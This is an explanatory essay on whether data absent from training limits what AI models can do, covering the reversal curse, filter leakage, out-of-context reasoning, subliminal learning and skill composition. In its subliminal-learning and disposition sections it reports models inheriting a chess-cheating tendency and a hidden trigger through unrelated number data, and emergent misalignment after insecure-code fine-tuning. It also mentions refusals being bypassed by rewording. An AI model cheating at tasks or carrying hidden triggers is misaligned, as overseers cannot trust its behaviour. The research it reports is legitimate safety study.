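# Does Absence from Training Data Limit What an AI Model Can Do?

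## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Modern AI models acquire most of their abilities from data. A developer gathers a very large body of text, code, images or other material, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers inside it, until the model predicts that material well. People therefore often infer that a model will be unable to handle a subject if its training data held nothing about that subject. This inference appears in debates over whether AI can produce anything new. It also appears in safety work, where some developers use data filtering, the removal of chosen material before training, in the hope that the model will lack a dangerous ability (see "Removing a subject on purpose").

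The inference runs from "this model was never trained on X" to "this model cannot do X". It needs three premises:

1. X was absent from the training material.
2. A model does not learn what its training material lacks.
3. A model cannot do in use what it did not learn in training.

If all three hold, the conclusion follows, but each can fail on its own. Information about X may remain in the data after someone has tried to remove it (see "What remains in the data after a subject is removed"). A model may also learn to do things that no training example shows, either by combining skills it has already learned ("Combining and extending trained skills") or by trial and error ("Reinforcement learning and search without examples"). And a user may supply what training left out, through instructions, worked examples or a search engine ("Prompts, examples and tools at the time of use"). The experiments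 in "Removing a subject on purpose" and "Models trained only on old text" test the inference as a whole, because the researchers controlled the training data.

### Stages of training

"Never trained on X" is ambiguous because most models go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict a large body of text or other data. For example, given "The capital of France is", the model learns to make "Paris" the most probable next word.

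Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements about categories and their properties that its pretraining data did not contain. They then applied reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and adjusts the model according to those scores. The model wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering questions about the new facts, and the score depended on whether the answer was correct.

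A test is out of distribution if it is unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as length, combination or subject. Chaudhry and colleagues held out a second collection of facts for such a test. These facts had appeared in the model's fine-tuning but not in its reinforcement learning. Training coverage (which subjects, tasks and behaviours the training material contains, and how often) can therefore differ between stages, so a statement about it should name the stages it refers to.

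### What "can" means

A capability is what a model can do under some stated prompt, tools, budget and amount of further training, whether or not it does so by default. A model that fails at a long calculation when it must answer at once may succeed if it can write out the steps or use a calculator. A model trained to refuse a request may do so a thousand times, then comply when someone rewords it. Each failure shows how the model performs under one set of conditions, not that it lacks the ability. The ability may be latent, meaning it is present in the trained model but hidden under ordinary prompts. Elicitation is the effort to bring out such an ability.

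To claim that a model has a capability, an evaluator needs reliable success over a range of cases and some reason to think that the model is performing the task, not something else that happens to produce the same answers. A program that prints random characters will eventually print a correct proof without being able to do mathematics. A model that has memorised the answers to a test may get every item right without the skill the test is meant to measure. For addition, an evaluator can change a number in the question and check that the answer changes, then reword the question and check that the answer stays the same.

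Under this definition, a reliable success under one permitted set of conditions establishes a capability, but failures rule out only the conditions that somebody tried. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measures how hard a behaviour is to elicit by tuning a string of artificial input tokens, without changing the model's weights, and recording how many tokens are needed. Getting a model to repeat a single token took very few tokens, while performance at chess kept improving with hundreds. The method can mislead an evaluator who stops early, because it is not always clear how much better a prompt could still become.

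A test of the claim needs to limit further training. Otherwise the question is trivial, because anyone with enough data and computing power could train the model on X and then observe that it can do X. The test also needs to specify whether the system is the model alone or includes any output filter. A chatbot with a perfect output filter cannot deliver a forbidden text to its users, although the underlying model may still be able to write one.

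### Facts, skills and dispositions

X may stand for a fact, a skill or a disposition, and absence has different consequences for each.

A fact is a piece of information, such as the name of a film's director. Many facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else determines them. If the training data neither states nor implies such a fact, a model can only guess it or look it up, so the claim is most plausible for facts of this kind.

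A skill is a procedure that works on new cases, such as adding numbers or finding the error in a computer program. Nobody expects the training data to contain every sum a model gets right. The absence of a particular case is therefore weak evidence that the model will fail on it, and how far the skill extends beyond the cases in training matters more.

A disposition, or propensity, is a tendency to act one way when several are possible, such as taking a risk or avoiding it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models the difference between a propensity and a capability statistically. The standard model of a capability assumes that having more of it never hurts performance. The paper models a propensity using a window with a lower and an upper bound, because a system can fail a task by being too cautious or too reckless. The standard capability curve is the special case in which the upper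 bound has no effect.

The claim applies poorly to dispositions, because a model in a situation that its training never covered will still produce some output, and that output will be cautious or reckless to some degree. The model therefore has some tendency even if its training data contains no examples of the behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the risks of language models depend increasingly on propensities as well as capabilities, and notes that the preferences a model states often diverge from its behaviour. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on asking the model about its tendencies.

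### What the training data leave open

A small example from algebra shows why data alone do not settle behaviour elsewhere. Suppose that a learner sees three training examples: the input 1 gives 2, the input 2 gives 4, and the input 3 gives 6. The function

f(x) = 2x

fits them all. So does

g(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every value of c, because the added term is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 10 the added term is c × 9 × 8 × 7, or 504c. There f gives 20 and g gives 20 + 504c, which is 524 if c is 1 and 0 if c is −5/126. With a suitable c one can have any answer at all at 10, and no error on the training examples.

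The input 10 was absent from training, so the learner's answer there depends on its inductive bias, the tendencies of a learning method that determine its answers where the data do not. A method biased toward straight lines will answer 20. If the process behind the examples was doubling, that answer is correct even though 10 was not in the training data. If the process was g with c equal to 1, the same answer is wrong by 504. Absence from training therefore does not by itself make a learner unable to answer correctly.

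A large neural network is in the same situation, with far more inputs. Many settings of its weights fit the training data about equally well, and its design, training objective and optimisation procedure all influence which one training produces.

It follows that absence cannot by itself guarantee inability, though it can still be evidence. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

odds of "cannot", given absence = prior odds of "cannot" × P(absent | cannot) / P(absent | can)

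Absence is evidence of inability whenever the fraction on the right is greater than 1, which means that X is missing from training more often among models that cannot do X than among models that can. Absence guarantees inability only if P(absent | can) is zero. A single model that does X without training on X removes the guarantee but may leave the evidence almost as strong. This difference matters for inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing ("Training coverage as a safety argument").

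### Presence in training and the reversal curse

Inferring ability from presence in the training data is no safer. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on facts about invented celebrities, such as which film Daphne Barrington directed. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, either all with the name first or all with the description first. When the questions followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model answered 50.0% correctly for the name-first facts and 96.7% for the description-first facts. When the questions reversed the order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1% respectively. Given the description of a name-first celebrity, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help.

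The training objective partly explains this. A model that predicts text from left to right learns from "A is B" to produce B after A. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, nothing in that sentence directly reinforces producing A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, since many facts are rare even in very large datasets. They reduced it by also training on reversed text.

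Whether the reversal curse supports the claim that absence means inability depends on how one describes what was absent. The models could not answer the reversed question, and the reversed sentence was not in the training data, but the information it expresses was. Berglund and colleagues also note that the same kind of model easily makes the reversal when the original sentence is in the prompt. The failure concerns the use of facts stored in the weights, and later work has shown that it varies considerably with the training method.

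*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while the left-to-right model Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found a similar gap on the invented celebrities. BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, reached 86.4% on reversed questions, while ordinary next-word training left accuracy near zero. When the researchers repeated BERT's training without ever hiding the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%. The successful models appeared to store the two directions of a fact separately, although the tests could detect only linear relations. This result favours the claim, at least at a fine grain, because the models answered the reversed question only after practice at predicting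 the entity it asks for.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a left-to-right model to reverse facts without training it on the reversed versions. They fine-tuned a Llama model of about one billion weights on 100 randomly paired couples and added sentences of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on questions such as who Bob's wife is rose from zero to about 50%. None of the added sentences states who Bob's wife is, although replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" would produce one that does. Adding the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names, and was near 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long.

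Ma and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer network, why the extra sentences can help. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards a solution that minimises the nuclear norm, a measure of the weight matrix's size. That solution gives every candidate wife the same score when the network is trained on the forward facts alone, but gives the correct one the highest score when the identity sentences are added. They also varied weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, in the billion-weight model. Accuracy on the reversed questions was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The training sentences were the same each time, so training coverage cannot explain the difference. Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that changing the model's design also broke the curse, without specialised data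 augmentation.

More computation at the time of use helps in part. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to reason before answering. After reinforcement learning, it could join two separately learned facts about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. It also improved on the collection of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered. On strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, it did better than chance but much worse than the model with the facts in its prompt.

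Recent large models still often fail to produce facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer direct and reversed questions about it in different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not produce directly. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but not when it chose the answer from a list. A wrong answer from such a model is therefore poor evidence that its training data lacked the fact.

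## What remains in the data after a subject is removed

The claim's first premise, that X was absent from the training material, is hard to establish for a large model. The material can run to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), more than anyone can read, so developers rely on automatic filters to remove a subject. These filters miss some documents about the subject. Other documents never mention it but together contain enough evidence to work it out. Text generated by another AI model can also pass on that model's traits, even when a reader would find no trace of them in the text.

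### Documents that the filter misses

Suppose that a training set has N tokens, that a share p of them concern the subject, and that a filter catches a share r of those. The number left is

N × p × (1 − r)

With a trillion tokens, 0.1% of them on the subject, and a filter that catches 99%, this comes to

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10,000,000 tokens.

A book of ordinary length has about 100,000 tokens, so the model would still train on the equivalent of a hundred books about the removed subject. To get down to one book, the filter would have to catch 99.99% of the text on the subject. A developer can usually catch more by filtering more aggressively, but when the subject is rare, this can remove more unrelated text than text on the subject. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of the other text, the developer loses about 10 billion tokens, ten times as much as there originally was on the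 subject.

The documents that a filter misses also follow patterns. Keyword filters miss paraphrases, slang, misspellings and text in other languages, and filters that rely on labels fail wherever a label is wrong. For example, a book catalogued under 1890 may have an introduction from 1990, which is one way modern facts get into models meant to be trained only on old text (see "Models trained only on old text"). Developers may overestimate the catch rate, because they measure it on documents that people have already recognised as being about the subject, and those tend to be easier to catch.

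Whether the remaining text matters depends on whether the removed subject is a fact or a skill. A fact fits in a sentence, and Berglund and colleagues taught GPT-3 invented facts with 30 paraphrases of each, although they did so in fine-tuning, where the facts were not mixed in with a trillion other tokens. A skill usually takes more examples. "Removing a subject on purpose" covers how much ability survives deliberate filtering in practice.

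Machine translation is a well-documented case in which remaining data helped explain an ability that models had apparently not been trained for. Early large language models translated surprisingly well, although their developers had not deliberately given them the translation examples used to train dedicated systems. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for the source of this ability in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights trained on 780 billion tokens.

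The researchers split the data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and used a language detector to find pieces that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. Within each mixed piece, they converted the sentences into vectors that represent meaning and paired sentences across the two languages when their vectors were close. Only 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and only 0.34% contained a translated sentence. Because the data were so large, this still amounted to more than 30 million translation pairs, with at least thousands for every language they checked. The true number is higher because they looked only for whole-sentence translations to or from English.

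The pairs were also good enough to learn from. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

To see how much PaLM's ability depended on these examples, the researchers trained smaller versions, with one billion and eight billion weights, on data in the same proportions. They repeated the training with the translation examples replaced by other bilingual text, with all bilingual text replaced by text in single languages, and with English text alone. The table gives the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no worked examples in the prompt.

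| Training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translation examples | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translation examples made up only 0.5% of the data, yet removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell far less. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smaller model's score fell by 5.9 points and the larger model's by 3.0.

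The experiment cannot establish that the larger model's score of 17.3 after training on English alone reflects an ability with no training behind it. Briakou and colleagues note that all their automatic tools make mistakes, and that they set out to remove most of each type of text, not all of it. They also cite Blevins and Zettlemoyer, who found that popular "English-only" training sets routinely contain a noticeable amount of other languages. The surviving ability was confined to languages written in the Latin alphabet. For a middle group of languages that includes Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the larger model's average fell from 13.0 to 4.7. Briakou and colleagues suggest that the larger model made better use of two weak sources, the foreign text that the language detector had missed and the resemblance between English and its neighbours.

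The incidental examples explain much of the small model's ability and a modest part of the larger one's. They may matter less as models grow only because larger models need fewer of them, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on filtering. However, two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the larger model was probably undertrained because it had the same amount of data as the smaller one.

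The remaining translations also helped the researchers find better prompts. Among the translations in PaLM's data, they found the labels people naturally put before them, such as "Français:" instead of "French:". When they prompted the full PaLM model with labels in the target language, its average score for translating out of English, on a different scale called chrF, rose from 31.1 to 45.0. Much of the gain came from the model answering in the right language more often. An evaluator who tried only the English labels would have underestimated the model's ability to translate.

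### Facts implied by many documents

Even a filter that removes every document about a subject can leave documents from which the removed facts can be inferred. For example, a developer might delete every page that states a dangerous fact but keep ordinary laboratory protocols that hint at it. A model might still work out the fact by combining these hints. This would be out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts it saw in training that do not appear in the prompt.

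*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested inductive inference, in which the conclusion follows only from many training examples taken together. The researchers gave each of five large cities a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between the labelled cities and known ones, such as the 16,900 km between City 50337 and Sydney. None of the statements identified the labelled cities. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not simply copy a close neighbour, and added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures from pretraining.

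The unknown city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from another known city gives a second circle, which crosses the first in at most two places. A third distance usually determines which is correct. A filter that inspects documents one at a time would find nothing to remove, even though a handful of them together are enough to locate the city.

After training on about 5,000 statements for each label, the model had to identify City 50337 without any distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It named the correct city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions that needed a further step. When asked to choose a common food of the city from a list whose other options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct food a probability of 57%.

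In another task the researchers trained the model on the outputs of 19 simple functions with random names. A training example might show that one function returns 6 for the input 19. The model then had to write the function's definition, which in this case is x divided by 3 and rounded down. It did this for most of the simple functions, including some with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but struggled with functions that both multiplied and added. It could also give the input that produces a given output, although it had trained only on giving outputs for inputs. The reversal curse did not prevent this, and the researchers suggest that the model was applying what it already knew about inverting functions. The model was worse at combining two learned functions. It beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20 when it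 had to add or subtract them, even though the researchers had trained it on such combinations of other functions.

The coin task required the model to pool far more evidence. Each training document recorded a single flip of a named coin, and some coins were biased. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

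A model might get some of these questions right by guessing, since an answer like "x + 14" is a natural guess for any simple function. The researchers therefore compared the probability the model assigned to the right answer with the probability it assigned to that same answer when asked about a different label or function name. The trained models beat this baseline on all five types of task, but not always by much. In one task, the training data mixed two functions and named neither. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still performed poorly.

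The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. The model then did no better than the baseline on the cities and the coins. This suggests that the fine-tuned models probably settled on the answer during training, rather than recalling the documents and working it out when asked.

The experiments have an important limit as a test of filtering, because the models had already learned about Paris and how to add 14 to a number. They had to connect a new label with something familiar, whereas a model trained without a subject would have to construct the missing idea from traces in the remaining data. Treutlein and colleagues judged in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to do this where safety was at stake. They also noted that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

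Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) got a much more negative result in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They invented people with names such as XenoGlimmer and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights on simple facts about when these people were born. They made sure the model answered more than 90% of questions about these facts correctly, then asked it for conclusions that followed from two of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, they also trained the model to write down the facts it needed before answering.

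| Inference | Chance | Facts in training | Facts in the prompt | Training to recall first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From two birth years to whether they match | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| From one birth year and "same year" to the other person's birth year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| From two "same year" facts to a third | 50.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

The model could make all three inferences when the facts were in its prompt, but none of them when it had seen the facts only in training. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text or adding worked examples of the inference barely helped. Training the model to recall the facts before making the inference worked for comparing two birth years, which it could recall separately. In the other two tasks, the model had to get from one person to another through a "same year" fact, and it retrieved the right fact 0% of the time.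 Hu and colleagues connect this failure to the reversal curse.

They also tested whether the model could give a birth year it had learned in English when asked in another language, after it had learned to translate the person's name. Accuracy averaged 9.6% across nine languages, compared with 5% for guessing, and was highest in German, at 18%. If a filter works well in English but badly in another language, the facts it misses may therefore be of little use to someone who asks in English, at least with a model of this kind.

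A model can work out a city's identity from distances yet fail to work out a birth year from two sentences. Model size may be part of the reason, since Hu and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion weights. The amount of evidence also differed greatly, and the two kinds of training reward different things. A model that represents City 50337 as Paris can use that one fact to predict thousands of distances, so storing it reduces the training error on thousands of documents. Working out XenoGlimmer's birth year doesn't reduce the error on any training document, because predicting the text doesn't require it. The model would have to make the inference later, when someone asks for the year.

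This explanation is a conjecture, but an experiment on two other small models fits it. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues added new symbols to the vocabularies of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) and trained only the vectors that represent those symbols. The training examples stated, for instance, that each symbol was smaller than the next. The results were inconclusive when the examples gave only the minimum facts needed to derive the answers. When the examples were richer and more balanced, average accuracy over all the logical relations tested was 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, against a baseline of 49%.

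The models also compared two symbols more accurately when they were further apart in the order. If the models had been chaining facts together, distant pairs should have been harder, because they need more steps. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the models used something like a fuzzy number line, on which distant items are easier to tell apart. Placing the symbols on this line helps to predict all the training examples at once, much as placing City 50337 in Paris does.

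If this is right, a removed fact is easiest to recover when it helps predict much of the remaining text, as a hidden location or a physical constant behind many measurements would. A conclusion that depends on two stray sentences is harder to reach. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where deduction from training facts improved steadily with model size but remained difficult when the model had to link several facts in a chain.

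Neither negative result is strong evidence of a limit on current models. Hu and colleagues mostly asked for an immediate answer, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to reason first, and it could combine facts it had learned separately. A model that can list what it knows about a subject and work from there can connect hints from separate documents more easily than Llama 2 could. However, all these researchers used artificial facts and concentrated training sets. In an ordinary training set, the hints would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant documents, so the experiments show that a model can recover a missing fact, but not how often this happens.

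### Traits carried by unrelated text

A filter can also fail when the remaining text has no recognisable connection with the subject. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, although the output appears to have nothing to do with the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the basic experiment, which has five steps:

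1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a preference through an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They show the teacher a few numbers, such as 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, and its training data do not include the instruction.
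5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The result depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, and a teacher with a preference for cats. After ordinary fine-tuning on 25,800 sequences, which can change all the weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. With a rank-1 adapter, it did so 87% of the time. This adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a tightly restricted correction to each weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 2,000 adjustable numbers, while ordinary fine-tuning can change all one million.

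A more restricted student acquires more of the trait. The teacher's instruction makes some number sequences slightly more probable, so a student can predict the sequences slightly better by behaving as if it had the same instruction. It can also reduce its error by memorising them one by one. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the student favours the first solution because it is simpler. More distinct sequences should have the same effect, since each is one more to memorise. With 500,000 different sequences, even the unrestricted student acquired a strong preference for cats. For the less restricted students, repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not make up for the lack of variety.

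These results correct some earlier ones. Other researchers had seen no transfer with ordinary fine-tuning, and one group had concluded that subliminal learning was merely a product of adapters. A dataset found harmless under one training method may therefore still be harmful under another.

Most of the evidence suggests that teacher and student need to share a base model. In the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter when the teacher has acquired its trait through fine-tuning. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that gives the effect on the output of a small change in each weight. If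 the student takes one gradient step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

ηJᵀJΔ.

Multiplying this change by Δ, to see how far it points in the teacher's direction, gives

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the step does not take the student away from the teacher's fine-tuned weights, and usually takes it a little closer. The calculation covers only small changes and says nothing about whether the student gets close enough to show the trait. If the two models start from different weights, it no longer applies, because the same change in output may require unrelated changes inside each model.

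The shared-base rule has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Such transfer is stronger in a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of producing numbers. A second language model, told which preference to look for, removes answers that seem to hint at it, yet students still acquire the preference. Later investigation found that the remaining answers contained faint clues, which people and language models could often identify by reading the answers. Phantom transfer is therefore at least partly the result of an imperfect filter. The number experiment is harder to explain that way. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same sort of transfer in models that handle images, again through an unrelated task with numbers.

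*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could acquire a skill in this way, rather than a preference such as a liking for cats. The researchers made up a skill to be sure that it was absent from pretraining. They generated a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four input numbers into four output numbers, and fine-tuned a teacher model on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. The teacher then answered 10,000 ordinary requests and continued 250,000 lists of words. The researchers removed everything that contained digits or words related to the task, and trained a student from the same base model on what was left.

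They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. The teacher reached 0.92 and the student 0.38. A simple linear formula fitted to the real examples reached 0.27, so the student had learned something about the network that a linear formula misses. The original model could not attempt the task, as only 0.1% of its answers consisted of four whole numbers. When the researchers instead described the network in the prompt or gave the model up to 128 examples, it did worse than if it had given the average answer every time. The transfer was similar but weaker with two other random networks.

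This result depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the single token the teacher chose. A student trained only on the chosen tokens learned to answer with four numbers but not which numbers to give, and its R² was 0.00.

Text alone strengthened a skill the student already had. The same base model, Qwen3.6, correctly counted a letter's occurrences in a list of words 27.3% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to do this well, collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests, and trained a student on them. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers limited both models' fine-tuning to certain layers. Training on the original model's answers to the same requests left accuracy at 26.6%, so the requests did not cause the gain.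 A student built on a different base model, Nemotron, gained nothing from the teacher's answers, though it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

The need for a shared base is reassuring for data filtering, because a developer who filters the pretraining data normally trains a new model from scratch, and that model starts from different weights than any model that knows the removed subject. The danger is greater during fine-tuning, when a developer trains one copy of a model on the output of another copy that has learned something extra. Developers do this often, and a search of that output for the extra subject could find nothing.

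### Changes in disposition

Subliminal learning can also change how a model tends to act. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences, again using the teacher's probabilities. The students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that did not cheat attempted it less often than the original model, so training on numbers alone did not cause the increase. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name, although their training data contained neither names nor French.

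Emergent misalignment likewise concerns a model's dispositions, not its capabilities. Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model became what Feng and colleagues describe as broadly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour also got worse in areas unrelated to code. This does not show that the model gained a new ability, since it may have become more willing to give harmful answers it could already write. But it does show that a developer can find no hostile or deceptive text in the fine-tuning data and still end up with a model that behaves badly.

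## Combining and extending trained skills

The claim's second premise is that a model does not learn what its training material lacks. Composition and extrapolation are two tests of this premise. In composition, a model combines skills it learned separately, as when it writes a limerick about tax law. In extrapolation, it applies a skill outside the range of its training examples, as when it adds numbers longer than any in those examples. Models succeed at both under some conditions and fail under others, so the premise holds only in some cases.

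### More combinations than passages

Suppose that a model knows 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor or drawing a logical conclusion. The number of ways to choose five of them is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains about 100 billion passages of 100 tokens. Even if every passage used a different set of five skills, the passages would cover only 1.2% of the possible sets. A model that succeeds on most sets must therefore succeed on many whose skills never appeared together in a training passage. This argument works only for short passages, because a long document uses many skills. A document that uses 20 skills contains 15,504 sets of five, so about 530 million such documents could in principle cover every set.

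Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, built a test on this idea. They listed 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that any model's training data would include them, and 100 fairly rare topics. For each question they drew a few skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short text on the topic that illustrated all the skills. In one case, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what most members of a group are like. It wrote a boast by a duellist who compared his victory to the fall of an object and blamed any possible defeat on uneven ground. When the researchers took the four-skill test themselves, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

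The table gives the percentage of combinations for which each model earned full marks in the hardest version of the test. This version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill the answer named. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and the best one counted.

| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 40 | 22 |
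| 3 | 66 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | not tested |
| 6 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

To find out whether GPT-4 could have seen these combinations before, Yu and colleagues estimated how many passages in a large open dataset would contain a given set of k skills together with a given topic:

(share of sentences with a given skill)ᵏ × (share with a given topic) × (number of sentences)

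For five skills, their upper limits give 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07 passages per combination, so at most 7% of the combinations can have appeared in the dataset. If GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, they would account for 7 of its 12 percentage points, and the other 5 would have to come from new combinations.

This estimate is fragile because it assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs, and because it depends on the size of GPT-4's training set, which they did not know. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, give the five-skill figure as 11% for a training set of 2 trillion tokens, which would account for almost all of the 12%. The six-skill result is more robust, because the expected number of passages is only 0.001 per combination. To account for GPT-4's 8%, the training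 set would have to be about 80 times larger than the estimate assumes. But that 8% is only eight successes out of 100 combinations, and GPT-4 did the grading, with spot checks by the researchers.

### Why combinations might come almost free

Yu and colleagues were partly inspired by Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which assumes that understanding any piece of text takes several skills, and that these skills occur together at random. In this theory, some of a model's errors in predicting new text are unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in many ways. The rest, called the excess error, come from things the model has misunderstood, such as which person a pronoun refers to. Scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, imply that the excess error roughly halves with each tenfold increase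 in both.

The central argument can be told with round numbers:

1. A model misunderstands 10% of texts. If one joins the texts at random in pairs, at most 20% of the pairs contain a misunderstanding.
2. After a tenfold increase in scale, the model misunderstands 5% of texts, so at most 10% of the pairs contain a misunderstanding.
3. The pairs now have the error rate that single texts had before. Since skills occur at random, one can treat each pair of skills as a single, more complex skill and repeat the original analysis.

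Arora and Goyal prove that when a model is scaled up tenfold, the larger model's guaranteed competence on pairs of skills equals the smaller model's on single skills. Two further tenfold increases extend the guarantee to sets of four and then eight. In their example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be good at most sets of eight, although there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets and it can have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

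Arora and Goyal's theory assumes that prediction error falls and does not explain how a network achieves this. Its guarantee also covers only text drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A combination of skills can be missing from that data because it happened not to come up in a finite dataset, or because something kept it out, such as a filter that deletes every text applying chemistry to weapons. The theory explains why a model might manage a combination that is missing by chance, but it does not show whether a model could manage one that was kept out.

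### Practice at combining

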